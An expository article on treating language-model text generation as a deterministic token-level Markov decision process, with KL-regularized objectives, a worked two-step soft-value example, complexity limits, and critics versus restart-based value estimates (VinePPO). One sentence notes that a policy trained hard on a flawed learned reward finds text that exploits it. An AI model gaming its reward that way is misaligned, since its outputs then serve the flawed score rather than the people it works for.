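# Text generation as a deterministic token-level Markov decision process

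## Prefixes as states and tokens as actions

A token-level Markov decision process is a mathematical model of how a language model writes text by adding one token, or small piece of text, at a time to the end of what came before. Researchers use it to steer trained models as they write and to train models by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards rather than by copying correct answers. It is a very simple decision process because each choice has only one possible result.

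Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. An autoregressive language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and returns the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate a response, a program feeds in the prompt, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and feeds the longer sequence back in. The loop stops when the program draws a special end-of-sequence token (EOS), which marks the response as complete.

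A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decision-making. At each step, the process is in some state and the decision-maker takes an action. The decision-maker then receives a reward, which may be zero, and the process moves to a new state, which may be chosen at random. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find one that maximizes expected total reward.

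### The definition

To fit text generation into this mould, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use a tuple (S, A, f, r, ρ₀):

- S, the states, are prefixes. A prefix is the prompt x plus the tokens generated so far.
- A, the actions, are the tokens of the vocabulary, EOS included.
- f, the transition, appends: f(s, a) = s followed by a.
- r, the reward, is a number r(s, a) for adding token a to prefix s.
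- ρ₀ is a probability distribution over prompts, which supplies the first state.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the model's first token is "Paris". The new state is the question followed by "Paris". If EOS comes next, the episode ends and a checking program can give a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026), emitting EOS moves the process to an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where it receives no reward. The token-level reward is zero at every step except the one that emits EOS, where it equals R(x, y), the score of the whole response y to prompt x. The paper also assumes that generation stops with probability one, which practitioners guarantee by capping the length. Some systems give partial credit for intermediate reasoning steps, which the definition permits, but usually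 there is a single reward at the end.

Rewards are normally not discounted. Many MDPs multiply a reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay, partly to keep infinite sums finite. Text episodes end, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) observes, so that reason does not apply and γ can be 1. Discounting would also penalize longer answers. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer that takes 1,000 tokens would be worth only about 37% of its score, measured from the prompt.

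This formulation predates today's chat models. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) treated a recurrent network as the agent and the next word as its action, with a reward at the end for word overlap with a human-written text. The state was the network's internal memory vector, not the text. *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) defined the state by the tokens produced so far and trained a second network to estimate the value of an unfinished output. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), which dealt with melodies and strings that encode molecules, noted that the next state follows deterministically and added a penalty for drifting from a frozen, pretrained model.

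Papers from 2026 still start from this formulation. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) considers only MDPs with deterministic transitions, fully observable states and outcome-only rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the formulation as a "significantly simplified, deterministic system" compared with the classical setting.

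### What is known and what is not

The transition is an exact rule, so nobody has to learn or estimate it, and a program can apply it with almost no computation. This is rare in reinforcement learning. A robot, for example, has to learn by trial what happens when it pushes a box.

For a mathematics problem, the reward may come from a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. For open-ended chat, it may come from a second network trained on human comparisons of responses. In both cases, the reward scores existing text and does not identify which text would have scored well. It usually applies only to complete responses.

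The worth of an unfinished response is harder still to obtain. Three standard quantities express it, all for a given policy π. The value V(s) is the expected total reward from prefix s onwards if π writes the rest. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation with the next token fixed to be a, and the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better that token is than the policy's average at that prefix. In a general MDP, Q involves an average over possible next states. Here there is only one, so

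Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(f(s, a)).

The action value of a token is its immediate reward plus the value of the prefix it creates. In the example about France, the prefix that ends in "Lyon" may have a value well above zero, since the model might go on to correct itself. The exact value depends on every continuation the policy could write, weighted by its probability. Ranzato and colleagues put the number of candidate outputs at W^T, where the vocabulary size W is around 10,000 and the sentence length T is 10 to 30 words, which gives between 10^40 and 10^120 candidates. The number is far larger for modern responses, which run to thousands of tokens.

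*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) notes that the transition function is known and deterministic, but the true advantage is generally unknown and practitioners have to estimate it. Most methods built on this MDP either estimate the advantage or avoid the need for it.

### The language model is the policy

In this MDP, the language model is the policy, π(a | s), rather than a model of the environment, even though it predicts the next token. The environment appends the chosen token to the prefix, which requires no neural network. All the randomness in a response comes from sampling the tokens.

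Retraining the weights, raising the sampling temperature (which flattens the token probabilities) and forbidding a word all change the policy but leave the transition function f the same. Rounding errors also affect only the policy. Han and Hu point out that training systems commonly use one piece of software for fast sampling and another for computing updates, and that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The text then comes from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, though both append tokens in the same way.

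All of this assumes that the model wrote every token after the prompt, which is no longer true once a tool or a user adds text.

### What follows from appending

The Markov property holds because the state is defined to contain the whole history, not because of any property of language. Jaques and colleagues call the same setup non-Markovian because each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, not just the latest one, but this disagreement is only about what to call the state. The Markov property also holds under a length limit, because the prefix determines how many tokens the response has used.

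The drawback of this convenient formulation is its enormous state space. Each token lengthens the prefix, so no episode visits the same state twice, and two long responses to the same prompt rarely share more than their opening. Storing a separate value for every state is therefore impractical outside toy examples. A network that estimates values has to generalise from the prefixes in its training data to new ones.

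For a fixed prompt, the prefixes form a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible next token is a branch, and complete responses are the leaves. Removing the last token from a prefix gives its only parent, so exactly one path leads to each prefix. In chess, by contrast, two orders of moves can reach the same position, and whatever a player learns about that position applies to both. The same string of letters can sometimes be split into tokens in two ways, and the two token sequences are then different states. Because the tree has no loops, one can compute the values exactly by working back from the leaves if the tree is small enough to write down.

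The probability of a response also becomes simple. In a general MDP, the probability of a whole episode is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each resulting state. Here every factor of the second kind is 1, which leaves

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_T | x, y_1 … y_{T−1}).

Shen and colleagues show that the environment's factors drop out of the training gradient in any MDP, because they do not depend on the network's weights. In text generation, these factors are also absent from the probability of a response, so anyone with access to the model can compute that probability exactly once the response is finished. Computing the exact probability of a robot's trajectory, by contrast, requires a model of the physics. Sampling text has to proceed token by token, but Han and Hu note that a single pass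 through the network yields the probabilities of all the tokens in an existing response.

Finally, generation can restart from any stored prefix. The prefix fully describes the state, so a program can return to that state by feeding the prefix back into the model. Kazemnejad and colleagues go back to intermediate prefixes, sample several new continuations from each, and average the rewards, which gives an unbiased estimate of V(s). They note that ordinary reinforcement-learning environments rarely allow this; Gym, a widely used toolkit, resets only to the start of an episode.

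Other researchers use restarts to assign blame for errors. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, take a failed solution, have the model identify its first wrong step, go back to just before that step and sample a group of new endings. Since the endings share everything up to that point, any difference in their rewards must come from what follows, and the training update applies only to the new tokens. Their actions are whole reasoning steps, but the state is still the prefix. The restart point matters, since continuations from prefixes without an error reached a correct answer nearly twice as often as continuations from prefixes with one. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) applies the same operation at the level of single tokens, so that many sampled endings share one prefix.

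### The one-action view and the KL penalty

Text generation can also be modelled as a single action, where the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action and the score is its reward. This is called a contextual bandit problem. It has no intermediate states, so there are no prefix values to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues point out a mismatch in how models are usually trained on human preferences. Researchers learn the reward as if each response were a single action, then optimise it with an algorithm that works token by token. Researchers disagree about whether the single-action view is enough by itself.

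Both views share an objective. Maximising the reward alone tends to ruin a language model, because a learned score has flaws and a policy under enough pressure will find text that exploits them, at the cost of fluency. The standard remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref, and to charge the new policy for departing from it:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

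The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution π is from the reference distribution π_ref. It is the average of log(π / π_ref) over samples from π, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

As written, the penalty compares distributions over whole responses. The product formula turns it into a sum over tokens. Write s_t for the prefix at which the policy picks token y_t. Then

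KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))
= E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]
= E[ Σ_t log( π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t) ) ]
= E[ Σ_t KL(π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t)) ].

The first line of the derivation is the definition, and the next rewrites the logarithm of a product as a sum of logarithms. The last line follows because, at a fixed prefix s_t, the log-ratio averaged over the token that π draws is by definition the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The result is the chain rule for KL divergence. All the expectations are over text written by π, not π_ref, so a departure from the reference is weighted by the policy's probability of reaching the prefix where it happens.

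Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two tokens at some prefix, while the trained policy assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. The token-level KL at that prefix is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. If the policy reaches the prefix in one out of five responses, this adds about 0.07 nats to the total KL.

The full sum ranges over every prefix the policy might produce, so nobody can compute it for a real model, and researchers sample instead. The obvious method averages the log-ratios of the sampled tokens, but these are noisy. In the 90–10 case, a single draw gives either +0.59 or −1.61, although the true divergence cannot be negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, replace each sampled log-ratio with the exact next-token KL at that prefix, computed from the two models' output probabilities.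 They prove that this estimator is still unbiased and never has higher variance. It also made training more stable when they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early model, to write positive film reviews.

Training systems often include the penalty in the reward. In Shen and colleagues' version, every token receives −β log(π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)), and the last token also receives R(x, y). Rafailov and colleagues split the same penalty, putting β log π_ref into the reward and treating the remaining −β log π as a bonus for randomness. The total is the same, but "reward" and "Q-value" then mean different things in different papers.

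Tokens still depend on one another after the chain rule is applied. Each token affects which prefixes come later, and therefore the later KL terms, so the exact gradient credits it with its own log-ratio and all those that follow. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) discusses this in a setting where the KL term is the entire objective and a stronger teacher model replaces π_ref. Practitioners in that setting commonly keep only the immediate log-ratio, because the long sum is noisy and biased by length. This makes training steadier but ignores each token's effect on the rest of the response.

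## A two-step example solved by hand

Real response trees are far too large to solve exactly, but a two-step tree is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the first token is A or B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Every completion of A earns a reward of 0.6. After B, the reference model finishes well (reward 1) half the time and badly (reward 0) the other half. For example, A might begin a vague answer that always gets partial credit, and B a full calculation that comes out right or wrong. The only reward comes at the end, and the KL penalty coefficient is β = 0.25.

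| Response | Reference probability | Reward R | exp(R/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, any ending | 0.5 | 0.6 | 11.02 |
| B, good ending | 0.25 | 1 | 54.60 |
| B, bad ending | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The reference value V_ref of a prefix is the expected reward if the reference model writes the rest. It is 0.6 at A, 0.5 at B and 0.55 at the prompt.

A new policy can earn a reward above 0.55, but it is penalized for diverging from the reference model. Always giving the best response earns a reward of 1. The reference model gives that response only a quarter of the time, so the KL divergence is log 4 and the penalty is 0.35, which leaves 0.65. Always choosing A earns 0.6 minus a penalty of 0.17, or 0.43, which is worse than keeping the reference model. The best policy gets 0.741 after the penalty.

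### The soft Bellman recursion

The soft value V_soft(s) is the highest expected reward, minus KL cost, that any policy can achieve from prefix s onwards. Since the KL cost is a sum over tokens, one can choose the probabilities of the next token while assuming the best possible continuation after it. Write sa for prefix s followed by token a. Then

V_soft(s) = max over π(· | s) of Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + V_soft(sa) − β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) ],

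with V_soft = 0 once the response has ended. The first two terms in the bracket make up the soft Q-value, Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + V_soft(sa).

This maximisation has an exact solution. Define

W = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q_soft(s, a)/β) and π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q_soft(s, a)/β) / W.

The second definition rearranges to Q_soft(s, a) = β log W + β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)). Substituting this into the sum cancels π_ref and leaves

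β log W − β KL(π(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s)).

Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence is smallest at π = π*, where it is zero, so the maximum is β log W. Written out in full,

V_soft(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp( (r(s, a) + V_soft(sa))/β ),

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (r(s, a) + V_soft(sa) − V_soft(s))/β ).

The first line is the soft Bellman recursion. It is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum over actions replaced by a smoother function that also gives weight to the second-best token.

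On the tree, the calculation runs backwards from the leaves:

- V_soft(A) = 0.25 · log(11.02) = 0.6
- V_soft(B) = 0.25 · log(½ · 54.60 + ½ · 1) = 0.25 · log(27.80) = 0.831
- V_soft(prompt) = 0.25 · log(½ · 11.02 + ½ · 27.80) = 0.25 · log(19.41) = 0.741

The optimal policy picks B with probability 0.5 · 27.80/19.41 = 0.716. After B, it finishes well with probability 0.5 · 54.60/27.80 = 0.982.

These probabilities give an expected reward of 0.874 and a KL divergence of 0.528 nats. The penalty is a quarter of that, 0.132, and subtracting it from the reward gives 0.741 again. Most of the divergence comes from the second token, where favouring the good ending after B adds 0.432 nats. Favouring B at the start adds 0.097.

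*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the same solution as a lemma that covers both single tokens and whole responses. By the same lemma, the loss from using any other policy is exactly β times the KL divergence from that policy to the optimum. For the reference model, the divergence is 0.766 nats, so the loss is 0.191, the gap between 0.741 and 0.55.

### Why the recursion is linear

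Let z(s) = exp(V_soft(s)/β). Exponentiating the recursion gives

z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/β) z(sa).

There is no maximum or logarithm left. Each z is a weighted sum of the z's one token later, with fixed weights that do not depend on the policy.

The equation dates from 2006, when Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* described a family of decision processes without discrete actions. In these processes, a controller acts on a system that moves at random when left alone. It sets the probability of each next state directly and incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between its probabilities and the system's original ones. Few physical systems allow that much control, but text generation does because choosing a token determines the next prefix. The reference model supplies the original probabilities. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016)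 explicitly interprets Todorov's next-state probabilities as a random policy over deterministic actions. *Ground States of Quantum Many Body Lattice Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the soft Bellman equation in that form for a physics problem.

Todorov minimises costs and takes β to be 1, which differs from the setup here only in sign and units. He also attaches costs to states rather than actions. This makes no difference on a tree, because only one token leads to each prefix, so we can assign that token's reward to the prefix.

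Linearity holds only without discounting, because a factor γ in front of V_soft(sa) turns z(sa) into z(sa)^γ. It also requires the policy to control everything random about the next state, which is no longer the case when a tool or a user writes part of the prefix.

Substituting the equation into itself until every branch reaches a complete response removes the intermediate prefixes. With a single reward at the end,

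V_soft(s) = β log E[ exp(R(x, y)/β) ], where the reference model completes y from s.

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, calls the general version of this formula a path-integral representation. The formula gives the value of the best policy as an average over text generated by the reference model, so we can compute that value without first finding the policy. Todorov used this property to build a learning rule called Z-learning, which learned the optimal values in grid mazes from random walks. On larger mazes it was clearly faster than Q-learning, a standard method that estimates a value for each action in each state.

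### Token policies and the response-level optimum

In terms of z, the optimal probability of a token is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/β) z(sa)/z(s).

Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives a chain of ratios z(s₁)/z(s₀) · z(s₂)/z(s₁) and so on. Every z cancels except the one at the prompt and the one at the end, which is 1. What remains is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β)/Z, where Z = z(x) = E[exp(R(x, y)/β)] under the reference model.

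This is also the optimal policy in the one-action view. Applying the single-token KL argument to whole responses gives the same formula directly.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, prove the equivalence in the other direction. They start from the response-level formula and sum over all possible futures to get the probability of each token. (They use "soft value" for z itself, without the logarithm.)

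The three responses in the example confirm it. The formula gives the good B response a probability of 0.25 · 54.60/19.41 = 0.703, which equals 0.716 · 0.982. The bad B response gets 0.013 and A gets 0.284.

The cancellation depends on using soft values. Zhang warns that a common alternative, reweighting each token by its ordinary advantage under the current policy, generally has a different optimum. On the tree, the advantages under the reference model favour A at the first step, so that method would give B a probability below one half.

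Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that forbidding unwanted tokens also gives the wrong distribution. Suppose the only requirement is to avoid the bad ending, and the goal is to match the reference model's distribution over the remaining responses. A and the good B response have reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, so B should come first a third of the time. A filter that deletes the bad ending only at the second token still picks B half the time. The first choice has to account for how much of the probability after B the rule removes, and z carries that information back to the first step.

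Cohen and colleagues use the token formula to correct a language model's logits, the raw scores it converts to token probabilities. Adding log z(sa), which equals V_soft(sa)/β, to each token's logit gives exactly the optimal policy. In the example, this adds 2.4 to A's logit and 3.325 to B's, and the difference of 0.925 raises B's probability from 0.5 to 0.716. The ideal correction usually changes with every prefix, but Cohen and colleagues try one fixed correction per vocabulary token, reused at every step. This recovers the optimum only if the ideal corrections follow the same pattern at every prefix. Even so, it improved on the base models in mathematical and reasoning tests.

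### Why the two values rank A and B differently

V_ref ranks A above B, 0.6 to 0.5, while V_soft ranks B above A, 0.831 to 0.6. Both rankings are correct, but they are based on different policies for choosing the second token.

Under V_ref, the reference model writes the second token, and half of its B responses end badly. A decoder that can influence only the first token should therefore prefer A. Under V_soft, the optimal policy writes the second token too. After A, it cannot improve the reward, because every ending earns the same. After B, it can make the good ending almost certain, which raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.982. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.151 leaves 0.831.

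Todorov's 2009 paper contains a smaller example of the same trade-off. A player can bias a fair coin, with a penalty of 1 for heads and none for tails. At β = 1, the best bias still gives heads a probability of 0.27, because ruling it out entirely would incur too large a KL penalty. The choice after B is the same problem with β = 0.25, so the probability of the unwanted outcome falls to 0.018.

The ranking depends on β:

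| β | V_soft(A) | V_soft(B) | V_soft(prompt) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.562 | 0.581 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.620 | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.831 | 0.741 | 0.716 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.965 | 0.931 | 0.999 |

When β is very large, the penalty for departing from the reference model is so large that V_soft approaches V_ref. When β is close to zero, the penalty is negligible and V_soft approaches the reward of the best completion. The ranking switches at about β = 1.22.

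V_soft is never below V_ref, since a policy can always copy the reference model and incur no penalty. The two are equal only when all the completions have the same reward, as they do after A. For rewards between 0 and 1, Cohen and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's expected reward exceeds the reference model's by at least the variance of the reward times (1 − exp(−1/β)). After B, the variance is 0.25, so the guaranteed gain is 0.245, about half the actual gain of 0.482.

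### The cost of exact planning

The example needed sums over only three responses. The recursion is just as simple for a real model and visits each prefix only once, but there are too many prefixes to visit. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 100 steps give 50,000^100, or about 10^470, responses. Llama 3.1, an open model that Cohen and colleagues use, has 128,256 tokens, which raises the number to about 10^511.

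Todorov's linear equations scale well in problems where different paths lead to the same state, because each state needs only one value, however many paths reach it. He used them to solve a shortest-path problem on a map of 190,914 internet routers about five times faster than with ordinary dynamic programming. In text generation, different token sequences never lead to the same state. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) notes that with a vocabulary of size V, every prefix has V^k distinct futures of length k, so the savings of dynamic programming disappear.

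A reward that depends only on the first token is easy to plan for, because one step of the recursion is enough. But even very simple rewards can be hard to plan for. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) considers the probability that a text of T tokens ends in the word "love". If the tokens were independent, a single lookup would give this probability. In a language model, each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a direct calculation has to sum over every text that ends in "love".

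Results from complexity theory make it unlikely that a cleverer algorithm could avoid the sum in general. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives factoring as an example. One can easily write a document that gives a large number followed by its two prime factors, by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to produce the number first. If it could then efficiently compute the correct next-token probabilities, it could factor any such number given in a prompt, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

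Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. They construct texts that contain a logical formula followed by true-or-false values for its variables, and give positive weight only to texts whose values make the formula true. Checking a finished text is easy, but the correct probability of the first value can reveal whether any values make the formula true. Deciding this is the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. Under a common assumption about such problems, no model of reasonable size can compute all of these probabilities, however long it is trained. The paper shows that approximating them within a constant factor is also hard, even in a version where every text has positive weight.

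Their weights come from a score on whole texts and involve no reference model. Kim and colleagues prove a version closer to the KL problem. They start with an efficient language model and an efficient yes-or-no check on its responses, and show that if P ≠ NP, then in some cases no efficient left-to-right model reproduces the first model's distribution restricted to the responses that pass. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the KL optimum approaches this restricted distribution as β goes to zero.

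Exact soft values are hard at β = 0.25 too. Suppose the prompt is a formula with n variables, the reference model guesses their values at random, and a correct solution earns 1. If k of the 2^n possible answers are correct, then

z(prompt) = 1 + 53.6 · k/2^n.

Anyone who could compute V_soft exactly could work out k, the number of solutions. The same is true of V_ref, which is k/2^n. The transitions are as simple as in any other text generation problem, so the difficulty comes entirely from the reward and the number of possible answers.

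Approximate values can be easier to compute than exact ones. If there is one solution among 2^100 guesses, z is so close to 1 that treating it as 1 barely worsens the policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, averaging exp(R/β) over 1,000 reference completions estimates V_soft at any prefix with a standard error of at most about 0.03. At β = 0.05, the average can depend on extremely rare successes, and reaching the same relative accuracy in z can take about nine million times as many completions.

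Small samples also underestimate V_soft on average, because the logarithm is concave. With one completion, the estimate is that completion's reward, which after B averages the reference value of 0.5. With two completions, the average estimate is 0.67, still well below the true value of 0.831. Planning also needs an estimate for every candidate token at every step. With 50,000 candidates per step, 100 steps and 1,000 completions per estimate, writing one response would take five billion completions.

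Rejection sampling doesn't need prefix values. Kim and colleagues draw complete responses and discard those that fail the check until one passes. This also works for graded rewards up to 1 if the program keeps each response with probability exp((R − 1)/β), and the responses it keeps then follow π* exactly. On the tree it keeps 36% of them, so it needs about three attempts. If most responses score zero, it needs up to 55 attempts on average at β = 0.25 and up to 485 million at β = 0.05. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by first training the model to pass the check more often, which slightly changes the distribution.

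Another option is to search only the promising parts of the tree. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each prefix by how much more likely it is under a small model trained on human preferences than under the same model before that training. Guiding the search with these scores raised the average reward of Llama3-8B's summaries from 1.89 to 2.19. The paper treats the log-ratio of the two likelihoods, multiplied by β, as the value of the prefix. For an optimal policy with a reward only at the end, this quantity actually equals V_soft(s) − V_soft(prompt). For B it is 0.25 · log(0.716/0.5) = 0.09, the difference between 0.831 and 0.741. V_soft(prompt) is the same for every prefix of a given prompt, so leaving it out does not change their ranking.

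## Learned critics and the one-action alternative

Exact prefix values are infeasible to compute for a real model, so training has to use estimates. The standard algorithm that uses them is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It trains the language model, which is the policy, together with a second network, the critic, which predicts V(s), the expected final reward if the current policy completes prefix s. Several popular algorithms drop the critic and treat the whole response as one action, and researchers disagree about how much this loses.

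PPO samples responses from the policy and then changes the weights to make the better tokens more likely. The gradient it estimates is

∇J = E[ Σ_t A(s_t, y_t) ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) ],

where J is the expected reward and A is the advantage. A token with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and a token with a negative one less so. PPO takes several small steps on each batch of responses. To stop the policy from moving too far from the version that wrote them, it removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

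### The advantage as a difference between values

Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity called the temporal-difference (TD) error, r + V(next state) − V(current state). In a general MDP, the next state is partly a matter of luck, so even with a perfect V this is only a noisy estimate of the advantage. Shen and colleagues show that it is correct on average. In text generation, the token fixes the next prefix, so with a perfect V there is no noise:

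A(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s).

Kazemnejad and colleagues note that this form depends on the environment being deterministic. Determinism also makes a separate Q-network redundant in PPO, because Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(sa). A network that outputs Q for the whole vocabulary at once can save computation for a decoder that compares many candidate tokens, but PPO needs the advantage of only the sampled token, and the critic already evaluates the resulting prefix.

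If the policy in the two-step tree starts as a copy of the reference model, the values are 0.55 at the prompt, 0.6 at A and 0.5 at B. Choosing A has an advantage of +0.05 and choosing B has an advantage of −0.05. After B, the good ending has an advantage of +0.5 and the bad ending −0.5, while every ending after A has an advantage of zero. Along the good B response, the advantages add up to 0.45, which is the reward of 1 minus the prompt's value of 0.55. The intermediate values cancel in this sum, so the advantages divide the response's gain over the average response among its tokens.

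The first update makes B less likely, although the KL-regularised optimum favours it. It also makes the good ending more likely. Once the policy chooses that ending more than 60% of the time, V(B) rises above 0.6 and B's advantage turns positive (ignoring the KL penalty).

### Generalised advantage estimation

Since a real critic makes errors, PPO usually combines its predictions with the reward that the response actually received. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) does this by adding up the TD errors from the current token onwards. Without discounting, and with δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

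Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0 only the first difference remains, and any error in the critic's values directly affects the estimate. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the final reward minus V(s_t). That estimate doesn't depend on the critic's values for later prefixes, but it includes the randomness from sampling every later token.

Suppose the critic values B at 0.7 instead of 0.5 and is right everywhere else. With λ = 0, the advantage estimate for choosing B is 0.7 − 0.55 = +0.15, which has the wrong sign. With λ = 1, the estimate is +0.45 when the response ends well and −0.55 when it ends badly, and the average is the correct −0.05. With λ = 0.95, the average is −0.04, because a twentieth of the critic's error of 0.2 remains. If the critic were perfect, λ = 0 would be best, since each TD error would be the exact advantage and later terms would only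 add noise.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.95 to 1 in their own PPO runs and found that 1 worked best. At that setting, the critic supplies only the number to subtract from the final reward, yet for a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic and its optimiser take up 112 GB of memory. The critic usually starts as a copy of the initial language model or of the reward model, with the output layer replaced by one that returns a single number, and it learns by regression on the rewards of sampled responses.

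### How accurate critics are

To test the critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B, an open mathematics model, on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then took prefixes from its solutions, sampled 256 continuations from each, and used the average reward as the true value. The critic's predictions came within 0.05 of the true value for at most about 65% of prefixes. It gave high values to some prefixes that almost never led to a correct answer and low values to some that almost always did.

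A critic's values could be on the wrong scale and still rank the options correctly, so Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic valued the best one most highly. For most of training, it did about as well as random guessing. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. They suggest that the critic can rely on memory for openings, which closely resemble the training data, but that later prefixes are too varied for this.

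Too little training doesn't seem to explain this. The critic's explained variance, a standard measure of fit, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which practitioners would normally consider healthy. But a critic can score well on this measure by predicting which problems are hard, which doesn't help it compare two ways of continuing the same problem.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found direct evidence of this pattern. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained a critic on its solutions, and measured the critic's average error on about 5,000 intermediate prefixes from roughly 1,000 mathematics problems. As a baseline, they assigned every prefix the average reward of 40 responses to its problem. The baseline's error was 0.164. At λ = 1, the critic's error was 0.161 on unseen problems and 0.152 on training problems. Its predictions clustered tightly around the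 average for each problem, so it had learned little about the prefixes themselves.

These errors look larger than they are because Chen and colleagues estimated the true values from only 20 continuations each. At a prefix with a success rate of 0.5, even a perfect critic would appear off by about 0.09 on average. The noise makes it harder to tell good critics from bad ones, but it can't explain why the predictions cluster around the problem average.

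### Measuring values by restarting

Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with restarts. It samples nine new continuations from the start of each reasoning step, which is roughly a line or a clause, and averages their rewards to estimate the value of the prefix. Every token in a step receives the same advantage, which is the average after the step minus the average before it. The model never trains directly on the extra continuations.

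With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, the standard error of the average reward over K continuations is √(p(1 − p)/K). For nine continuations at p = 0.5, this is √(0.25/9), or about 0.17. An advantage is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error can reach 0.24. On the tree, nine continuations from B succeed six or more times in about 25% of cases, and B then appears better than A. Reducing the standard error of a single average to 0.05 would take 100 continuations.

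If a prefix's true success rate is 0.5, the average of nine continuations can never be within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9. Yet Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value for 70–90% of prefixes. Most of those prefixes must have had success rates close to 0 or 1, where sampling error is very small. This fits their finding that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success.

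In one example, the model has to find g(4) from the equations f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. It sets x = 4 instead of solving f(x) = 4. That step gets an advantage of −0.6, and all later steps get zero because the solution has already failed. In another example, two routine steps in adding fractions get −0.3 and +0.4, although neither contains a mistake or an insight. Values of that size are within two standard errors of zero.

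Training can tolerate the noise from sampling continuations because it averages out over many updates, whereas a critic's errors are systematic and don't average out. Even one continuation per prefix gives an unbiased gradient, though accuracy improved as Kazemnejad and colleagues increased the number from one to three to nine.

The experiments compared VinePPO with PPO and several methods that give every token in a response the same credit. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on MATH and on the easier grade-school problems of GSM8K, with a larger lead on MATH. It used the settings tuned for PPO, so the comparison isolates the value estimates. Each training step took longer with VinePPO than with PPO, 583 seconds against 312 for the 7B model and 380 against 80 for the 1.1B model. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of PPO's time on the larger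 model and a third on the smaller one.

These responses had at most 1,024 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that the number of extra continuations grows with the number of restart points. A solution with 20 steps and nine continuations per step needs 180 of them. If they are half as long as the solution on average, generating them takes as much computation as writing the solution 90 more times. Reasoning models write far longer solutions than this.

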